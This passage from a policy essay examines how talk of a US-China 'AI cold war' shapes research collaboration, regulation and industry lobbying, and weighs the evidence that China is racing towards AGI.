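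Zeng finds the dilemma in the events that followed ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT alarmed Beijing, which regulated chatbots and pushed Chinese companies to catch up. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 then alarmed Washington. Washington's alarm is well documented. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", and in April a House committee described it as a profound threat to American security, in the same week that Nvidia disclosed the halt to H20 sales. There is less reason to think that Beijing's fear produced DeepSeek, because the hedge fund behind the company had stocked up on chips before ChatGPT existed.

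Zeng (2025), in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, found that the Chinese military regards American AI with considerable admiration as well as fear, and is more interested in catching up than in overtaking. But a country that wants to catch up may still build a great deal, and its rival may mistake this for an attempt to overtake it.

So each side clearly watches the other and sometimes acts on what it sees. The theory also assumes that both governments only want to be safe, which is much harder to check. If Beijing intends to take Taiwan by force, or Washington really wants the "global AI dominance" named in its documents, then the other side's fear is justified, and reassurance wouldn't remove it.

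### Joint research and Chinese-born scientists

Critics also warn that treating AI as a security matter discourages scientists in different countries from working together. A paper by He and Heeks cites Alshebli and colleagues, who found that AI papers written jointly by Chinese and American researchers had more influence than similar papers either country produced without the other. Both countries would therefore lose out if this collaboration stopped.

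Scientific collaboration with China hasn't stopped, although the number of joint papers had almost stopped growing by 2021. That slowdown coincided with a pandemic that closed China's borders, and nobody has separated its effect from that of security concerns. The harm is easier to see in particular cases. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its trade blacklist. A year earlier, the academy had helped host the meeting at which Western and Chinese scientists agreed on red lines for AI. The blacklisting restricts only exports, but a university lawyer may well advise a professor to avoid conversations with the academy too.

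The evidence that suspicion has frightened Chinese-born researchers is much stronger. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese espionage that led to charges against academics. Many of the cases concerned undisclosed Chinese funding rather than stolen secrets, and several collapsed. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. Xie and colleagues, cited by He and Heeks, surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. About 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Forty-five per cent of those who had won federal grants now avoided applying for them.

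The survey covered every field of science, and the initiative began as a general campaign against trade-secret theft, so the survey can't show how much of the fear comes from talk about AI. Its findings still matter a great deal for AI because American laboratories rely heavily on researchers from China. A policy that drove away even a tenth of them would help Chinese AI more than most smugglers could.

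Kerry McInerney, a researcher at Cambridge, argues more broadly in "Yellow Techno-Peril", a 2024 article, that American talk of an AI arms race revives an old racist picture of Asians as a menace to the West. In this picture, China is a rival civilisation and not just a rival state. People can be seen as belonging to a civilisation even after they leave the country, so a Chinese engineer in California can come under suspicion as easily as an official in Beijing.

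Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, found the same tone after DeepSeek's success. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China". This is good evidence of how some people talk, but neither it nor McInerney's analysis of language measures the effects of such talk.

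Suspicion sometimes falls on the people trying to reduce the danger. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the "existential threat" from AI with two Chinese scholars. According to Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, allies of the technology industry criticised him for inviting them. Any AI safety agreement between the United States and China will need many more such meetings.

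### Regulation

One of the oldest warnings about talk of an AI race is that it weakens regulation. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge wrote that competition could tempt developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and that talk of a race was risky even if no race was taking place. People who think they are in a race have less patience for slow public discussion about what the technology is for. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that researchers describe AI in ways that encourage cooperation instead. Their argument was about what might happen, and there was little evidence at the time to test it.

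Companies have used the AI race to argue against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony, which followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese companies. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* finds the same argument in debates about monopolies, data privacy and public money for AI.

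It is less clear how often the argument has worked. Congress has failed for many years to pass a general privacy law, mainly because members disagree about whether it should override state laws and let individuals sue companies. They would probably still disagree if China had no AI. The best evidence that the argument has worked is Trump's statement in May 2026 that he doubted a planned order on AI oversight because he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. That may not have been his real reason, but it was the one critics had predicted.

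China is an awkward case for this warning. Its leaders also treat AI as a security matter, and they regulated chatbots earlier and more strictly than Washington did. They did so because they thought the chatbots themselves could harm the regime, whoever won the race. Security talk seems to weaken regulation when the danger is a foreign rival's AI, and to strengthen it when the danger is one's own. (Chinese censorship is not what most American critics have in mind when they ask for regulation.)

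### A prophecy that fulfils itself

The most serious warning is that people who describe an AI cold war help to start one. Robert Merton, an American sociologist, named such beliefs self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948. In his example, a false rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, so its customers withdraw their money and it fails. To fit the term, a belief must be false at first and then cause what it predicted.

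Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* explains how this could happen with AI. American companies tell Washington that any country left behind will be subject to the winner forever, and Chinese leaders can hear them too. If those leaders believe the claim, their reasonable response is to catch up as fast as they can or stop AI development altogether. Americans would then see a Chinese sprint and feel that they had been right.

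Graham Webster, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was worried about the "cold war" label within two months of the Wired essay that popularised it. Webster (2018), in *The US and China aren't in a "cold war"*, called the term outdated and harmful. American and Soviet science had developed largely apart, whereas the United States and China share what he called a "globally intertwined ecosystem". He gave two examples, both there and in *Stop Calling It A Cold War*. The Chinese phone maker ZTE nearly collapsed when Washington threatened to cut off its American chips, and Apple depended on Chinese factories and made a fifth of its revenue in China. People who think of China as another Soviet Union may try to cut such ties without seeing how much they would lose.

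Much of the separation that worried Webster has since happened, at least in chips. The talk of a cold war in 2018 may have been a self-fulfilling prophecy, or the people who talked that way may have judged the rivalry correctly. The order of events doesn't show which, because the separation would have come after the talk in either case.

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with a paper whose title called the AI race "the most dangerous fiction". In an essay that year for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued that China was not racing to AGI. They wrote that most of its influential policy advisers doubted AGI was near, that its leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They argued that the real race was between American companies, which used the idea of a Chinese AGI to justify it.

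If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right, the American race talk rested on a false premise. Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy also requires the false belief to make itself true, and their evidence counts against that. Americans had been warning of an AI race with China since 2017, yet by the pair's own account Beijing still hadn't joined the race to AGI eight years later. The idea that such talk will draw China into the race is still mostly conjecture, though it may take more time or a bigger shock than words, such as an American model that can break into Chinese networks.

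The First Cold War offers a better-documented case. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union ahead. By September 1961 US intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than about 25 long-range missiles ready to fire, and the real number was apparently four. The United States built a thousand Minuteman missiles anyway. The Soviet Union then rapidly expanded its own force and overtook the United States in numbers around 1970. Khrushchev's humiliation over Cuba in 1962 also encouraged the Soviet build-up, so the missile-gap scare was at most one cause of the later Soviet lead.

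The words "cold war" probably matter less than critics of the phrase suppose. Biden told the United Nations in September 2021 that the United States was "not seeking a new Cold War", and imposed the chip controls about a year later. Chinese planners would have responded to the loss of the chips whatever he had called it. But Klimentov and colleagues argue that the phrase makes complicated rivalries look like a familiar contest between two sides. They seem right about how people think, and the phrase might affect how a minister in Jakarta or Brasília chooses a supplier, but they don't show that it has changed a decision.

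Buzan helped to invent the theory behind this charge, so he has a particular reason to take it seriously. He accepts that his label carries this risk, but he answers in his 2026 report that seeing the present order clearly also shows what people can still change about it, including how to steer it "towards at least a cold peace".

He could also defend himself with his own theory, but he doesn't. Under that theory, a securitising move needs a speaker with authority who asks for exceptional measures. He is a retired professor writing for a peace institute, and he isn't calling for measures such as a ban on chips. But politicians can use his label for their own purposes, probably without his definition.

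### When the threat is real

Some of the threats officials describe are real. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, with Claude doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. A government would be failing at its job if it refused to treat this as a security matter for fear of sounding like a cold warrior.

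Staying silent about a security threat also does harm. For years German leaders described Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia, as a business project, although Poland and Ukraine warned that it was a weapon. By 2021 Russia supplied about 55 per cent of Germany's gas imports. When it cut the supply in 2022, after its second attack on Ukraine, prices rose sharply and the German government had to nationalise the country's largest gas importer. Treating gas as a security matter ten years earlier would have been expensive and annoyed Moscow, but it would have cost far less. American dependence on Chinese magnets could have ended similarly, and officials who had warned about it earlier would probably have sounded paranoid.

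A government can respond to a threat without treating everything connected with it as a threat. Anthropic's report is a good reason to share information about attacks and protect networks, but not to suspect a doctoral student from Wuhan. Most of the harm that critics describe comes from measures much broader than the danger used to justify them, and officials can narrow those measures without denying the danger.

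### AI as a danger to everyone

AI can also be treated as a threat to humanity rather than to one country, a kind of framing that Buzan and Wæver call *macrosecuritisation*. The threat is then the technology itself, or an accident with it, and the natural response is for governments to restrain themselves together. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that most of the American scientific and technical organisations in their sample describe AI this way. An example of this framing is the one-sentence statement of 2023 that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

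Deogin summarises a doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied ten attempts to present something as a danger to all humanity. Some succeeded at least in part, including those over the ozone layer, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons. Others failed, such as the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s. Sears found that they failed when the great powers cared more about national survival and gaining an advantage over each other than about the shared danger. If he is right, talk of national security does harm by crowding out the fear of a shared danger that could lead to an agreement.

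Deogin worries about texts like Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" (2024), which many people in American AI policy have read. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an investment firm, expects superintelligence soon and thinks the United States must have it first. Deogin counts 31 mentions of "national security" in the essay and 6 of "humanity". Word counts are a crude measure, but Aschenbrenner makes his priorities clear when he writes that he worries most about China, or another adversary, stealing the crucial model.

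In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) defend fear as a reason to govern military AI. They follow the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that people agree more easily on which evils to avoid than on what good to pursue. In their account, fear of nuclear catastrophe won public support for arms control, and scientists' warnings helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. They hope fear of autonomous weapons will do the same.

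The convention is a less encouraging example than they suggest. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out, the United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969 for its own security. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which it could do because the treaty included no inspections. Both governments signed out of fear, but that didn't ensure they would comply, and a treaty on AI would face the same problem.

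Some recent evidence supports the hopeful view. The second Trump administration showed little interest in talking to Beijing about AI until Anthropic's Mythos model revealed how much damage a model could do, no matter who used it. Within six months, the two governments had agreed to set up an incident channel. But the same fear can drive a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe American companies that agree AI could be catastrophic and conclude that they should build it faster, arguing that any slowdown would risk disaster from an unsafe Chinese AGI.

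How a government responds seems to depend on whose AI it fears. If it thinks a very powerful model could escape from its own laboratories, it has a reason to slow down and to want its rival to do the same. But if it fears only its rival's models, it has another reason to hurry each time someone warns of the danger.

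## Who gains from talk of an AI cold war

Some of the people who warn that a rival's AI is dangerous also sell what they say will counter it, so critics often conclude that talk of an AI cold war is mostly marketing. The critics have good evidence that companies use such talk and weaker evidence that it gets the companies what they want, but neither shows whether an AI cold war is under way.

### From a talking point to an institution

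AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* is the most detailed record of how the argument spread. The institute is a New York research group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Its timeline has about 50 entries from November 2017 to September 2023, starting with a speech in which Eric Schmidt predicted that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. These are the dates in the Chinese government's plan, published four months earlier, so Schmidt was presenting Beijing's targets as a forecast. The forecast for 2025 was wrong, since every leading model that year was American.

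Companies soon used China as an argument against breaking them up. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which a photographer captured, included the argument that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". A year later Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said people worried that China's big companies were "not going to be broken up". China did fine Alibaba about $2.8 billion in 2021 for abusing its market power.

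In September of that year, an industry group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that new antitrust bills would endanger national security. Twelve former security officials made a similar case in a public letter. Politico then found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

The commission that Garcia attacked closed on 1 October 2021, as Congress had intended. That month Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private organisation with much the same aims but no congressional mandate that could expire. Ylli Bajraktari, who had run the commission's staff, joined him. They modelled the SCSP on a project that the Rockefeller family had set up in 1956 to study American strategy in the First Cold War. The AI Now Institute notes that the SCSP has called technology platforms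 "tools of statecraft too powerful to ignore" and favours "non-regulatory approaches to governance" for AI.

The timeline is good evidence for this sequence of organisations, but weaker evidence that talk of a race became more common, because the institute chose the entries and did not count how often such talk occurred. It also wrongly dates the commission's final report to May 2021 instead of March, and credits a quotation from the SCSP's first report to two senators. Some entries don't fit the institute's argument. In July 2021 Joe Biden signed an order stating that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition, not tolerance of American ones. The commission itself had warned that the concentration of AI in a few large companies threatened American competitiveness, which a simple lobby for those companies would be unlikely to do.

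### Wang's advertisement

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page ad in the Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that pays hundreds of thousands of contractors to label and produce data for training AI. A code in the ad linked to a letter, which Scale AI also published. In it, Wang recommended that the government spend its AI money differently, review the rules that affect AI workers, make every federal agency's data ready for AI by 2027, produce more energy, and test advanced models while regulating AI according to how it is used.

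Wang's advice on spending would have suited Scale well. He wrote that the government put about 90 per cent of its AI money into algorithms, whereas leading companies spent 60 per cent on computing, 30 per cent on data and 10 per cent on algorithms. He wanted the government to move towards the companies' proportions. Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, reports that the government's other 10 per cent covered both computing and data. Matching the companies' share for data, which Scale sells, would therefore have added at least $200 million to data spending for every billion dollars in the budget.

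The letter's factual claims vary in quality. Wang wrote that China's government outspent America's "by about 10 times" on putting AI to use, but gave no source. In 2023 he had told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI. The two figures may measure different things, but nobody can tell from the letter. He was roughly right when he wrote that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 and no longer were. DeepSeek had released its R1 model the day before, and Epoch AI later estimated the average lag at seven months.

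Albergotti thinks it a "huge mistake" to dismiss Wang's ideas as self-interested hype, because the consequences of ignoring AI could be dire. That is a reason to check Wang's claims but not to believe them. It counts more in his favour that he had been giving the same warning for years. He grew up in Los Alamos, where his parents were physicists at the national laboratory, and he is probably sincere. His biggest reward also had little obvious connection with China. It came five months after the advertisement, when Meta paid about $14 billion for almost half of Scale and hired him.

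### What other companies asked for

Wang was far from alone. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the comments that OpenAI (2025) sent the White House that March, with at least one in every proposal. OpenAI cited China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and relax copyright limits on training data. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch".

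In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to safety-test their most powerful models before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used. A year later he signed a milder law. The firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since helped launch a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and oppose policies that would help China gain superiority.

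In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for such arguments in six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. At one of them, the head of a company that detects faked videos warned senators against copying China's approach to regulation, a version of the argument that treats strict regulation as itself Chinese. Senators of both parties probably held such views before any company's witness spoke, and six hearings can't show who persuaded whom. Leach also chose which passages to quote, so they illustrate the argument but don't show how common it was.

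### The ten-year freeze on state AI laws

The clearest test of the argument's power came in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to stop the states from regulating AI. Announcing a hearing in May, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not burden developers with European-style rules. OpenAI had already told the White House that state laws could weaken the economy and national security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for this view, that a country must give up safety rules to win the race.

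The freeze was section 43201(c) of the tax and spending bill that the House passed on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. For ten years, no state could have enforced a law that specifically restricted AI models or automated decision systems. The same section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its computer systems with AI. The House vote is weak evidence of what members thought of the China argument, because most were voting on taxes. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the freeze was in it and would have voted no if she had.

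In the Senate, Cruz made the freeze a condition of federal funding, so states that kept their AI laws would lose a share of the money for broadband and AI infrastructure. An early version applied to the government's $42 billion broadband programme, and a later one to a new $500 million fund. Governors and attorneys general of both parties objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, agreed with Cruz on a five-year freeze but backed out a day later. She said the freeze could let technology companies keep exploiting children and artists.

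On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. But the China argument had clearly failed to outweigh worries about children, musicians and the rights of states. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who uses the argument to support chip controls, had also opposed the freeze as too blunt.

The White House revived the idea later that month. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) said American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" to keep their lead, and proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. A president can't repeal a state law by himself, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money.

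In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft covered state laws on AI development and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By late September, Congress was unlikely to pass anything on AI before the November elections except perhaps a weak measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026).

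In little more than a year, the proposed freeze shrank from ten years to three, and its sponsors had to add audits of the companies it would help. The companies still did fairly well, because Congress had passed no general rules for AI developers either. But as with privacy law, China may have had little to do with the lack of rules.

### Suspicion in Brussels

In 2021, Bryson and Malikova similarly suspected that some people might be spreading the story of an AI cold war to disrupt new European rules, above all the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which the European Commission had proposed in December 2020. Europe could hardly restrict America's largest companies if it had to side with America against China.

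Their evidence was circumstantial. They noticed more talk of an AI cold war in the months before the two proposals, often in discussions of digital markets. After the original research, someone had added the misleading label "China" to the slide shown to Dutch ambassadors. A member of an international AI partnership had told Bryson that Europe should help to subsidise American companies. They also cited a leaked Google document about a campaign against European lawmakers. It showed that Google was ready to campaign against the rules, but not that it had spread talk of a cold war.

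The timing has other explanations. In the same months, Americans were electing a president and European governments were deciding whether to keep Huawei out of their phone networks, so people had other reasons to talk about China. Laurent Alexandre, the most vivid witness cited for the theory, also fits it poorly. He told the Council of Europe's committee about a technological third world war and attacked Europe's privacy law, but he wanted Europe to build its own AI giants and stop depending on foreigners, which is unlikely to have pleased Google.

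Bryson and Malikova said that many people who told the story had real security concerns. If anyone was using the story to try to stop the two laws, they failed, since the EU adopted both in 2022.

Malikova works for the Commission's competition department, which now helps to enforce one of them. Anyone who distrusts American lobbyists because of their interests could distrust her for the same reason. But she and Bryson published their data and had students repeat the work, so readers can check the patent counts without trusting anyone's motives.

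### Armies, Beijing and the critics

Armed forces gain from a frightening rival because legislators then give them more money. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The 2024 figure was still only about 0.2 per cent of that year's defence request. Bloomberg Government used a broader count and found $5 billion for 2020. An office that buys AI, or a supplier such as Palantir, had a strong reason to stress the Chinese threat, but the Pentagon as a whole was requesting much larger sums for other things.

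The Chinese government gains at home and abroad. Zeng describes the gain at home, where Beijing uses security to mobilise officials and companies. China announced a $47.5 billion chip fund in May 2024. Its AI companies also get help from state investment funds, public computing centres and vouchers for computing power, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). A Chinese executive who wants such help has as much reason to talk about American hostility as Wang had to talk about China.

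Beijing presents itself abroad as the injured party. Its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, used a Security Council meeting in July 2023 to accuse "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and building "exclusive small clubs". That image suits a government that wants poorer countries to join its own organisation. The complaint had a factual basis, since the United States had banned the sale of its best chips to China nine months earlier.

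Critics of AI cold war talk have interests too. The AI Now Institute wants stricter control of big technology companies, so it benefits if people see the China argument as a trick. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. This foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. It also funded research groups that Transformer thinks helped to shape Biden's policy towards China, so the funding hardly explains Transformer's criticism. Gilad Abiri, who wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, teaches law at Peking University. A hawk could use that to dismiss his article, but it doesn't show whether his argument is right.

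### Companies that want to sell to China

Nvidia would earn far more if Washington worried less about China. When the government halted sales of the H20 chip in April 2025, the company had to write off $4.5 billion. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided", and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed tightening them. Companies such as Airbnb, which save money by using Chinese models, have no reason to want those models banned.

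These companies rarely deny that there is a race. Nvidia argues that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said winning means the world runs on American technology. Anthropic thinks America wins by keeping the best chips at home. Advocates can therefore use "beating China" to justify either exporting the chips or banning their export, and a legislator cannot tell from the phrase alone which policy would work.

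Profit is also a poor explanation for the chip controls, the most drastic measure Washington has taken, because they cost American chip makers billions of dollars. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the idea of controlling computing power partly to people who worried about the safety of advanced AI, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Transformer names officials who worked on the controls, several of whom came from research institutes rather than companies that stood to gain. They could still have been wrong, but they probably weren't motivated by profit.

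### What a motive proves

A claim is very weak evidence when the person making it would be almost as likely to make it if it were false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China is racing to build superintelligence. A disinterested expert would report a race 90 per cent of the time if there was one and 30 per cent of the time, by mistake, if there wasn't, so the expert's report should raise the listener's estimate to 75 per cent. A contractor who profits from the race would report one 95 per cent of the time if it was real and 90 per cent of the time if it wasn't, so the contractor's report should raise the estimate only to about 51 per cent.

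The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a motive to exaggerate can leave testimony with almost no weight without turning it into evidence for the opposite. The listener's estimate does not fall below 50 per cent because a salesman agrees that there is a race. It would fall only if people with no reason to exaggerate looked for a race and failed to find one.

The same contractor's testimony would be worth much more if it went against his interests. In this example, he would deny there was a race 5 per cent of the time when there was one and 10 per cent of the time when there wasn't, so a denial should lower the estimate to 33 per cent. For the same reason, Jensen Huang's admission to senators that smugglers take Nvidia's chips to China deserves more weight than his argument for selling chips there legally.

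Motives are also hard to separate. Palladium distinguishes investors who probably care most about profit from Altman and Amodei, whose early writings suggest they really believe that whoever wins in AI takes everything. But someone can both believe this and profit from it. Even a sincere executive may be wrong, so finding out whether Altman believes it would not settle whether China is racing.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the sellers

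During the missile-gap scare, American estimates of Soviet strength followed the interests of those who made them. In June 1961 the intelligence staff of the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, thought the Soviet Union had about 120 long-range missiles ready to fire. The army and navy, which competed with the air force for money, thought it had only a few. All three services had a motive, so examining motives could not have shown who was right. Within months, satellite photographs showed that the army and navy were much closer.

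Independent tests now provide some check on claims about AI models. Epoch AI doesn't promote policy to either government, so its rough agreement with American government testers about China's lag is stronger evidence than the same claim repeated by any number of executives.

A secret Chinese race to superintelligence would be harder to detect, but it should leave traces. The government would have to gather scarce chips in a few places, spend far more on its leading developers, and probably restrict what their researchers publish and where they travel. Transformer found no sign that Beijing was pooling its computing power, a step the publication considers necessary for a serious state effort. In its latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, China says only that it will "explore" ways to develop general AI. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that openly want AGI, had raised about $2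 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Some evidence points the other way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Beijing may consider them a strategic asset, or it may fear that the Americans will arrest or question them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story becomes widely believed.

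The claim that regulation would make America lose its lead is easier to test. California's milder law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. American models were still ahead months later. We can't infer from one mild law what a strict one would do, but companies that predict disaster from the next law could estimate how many months of that lead they expect to lose, so that others could check the estimate.
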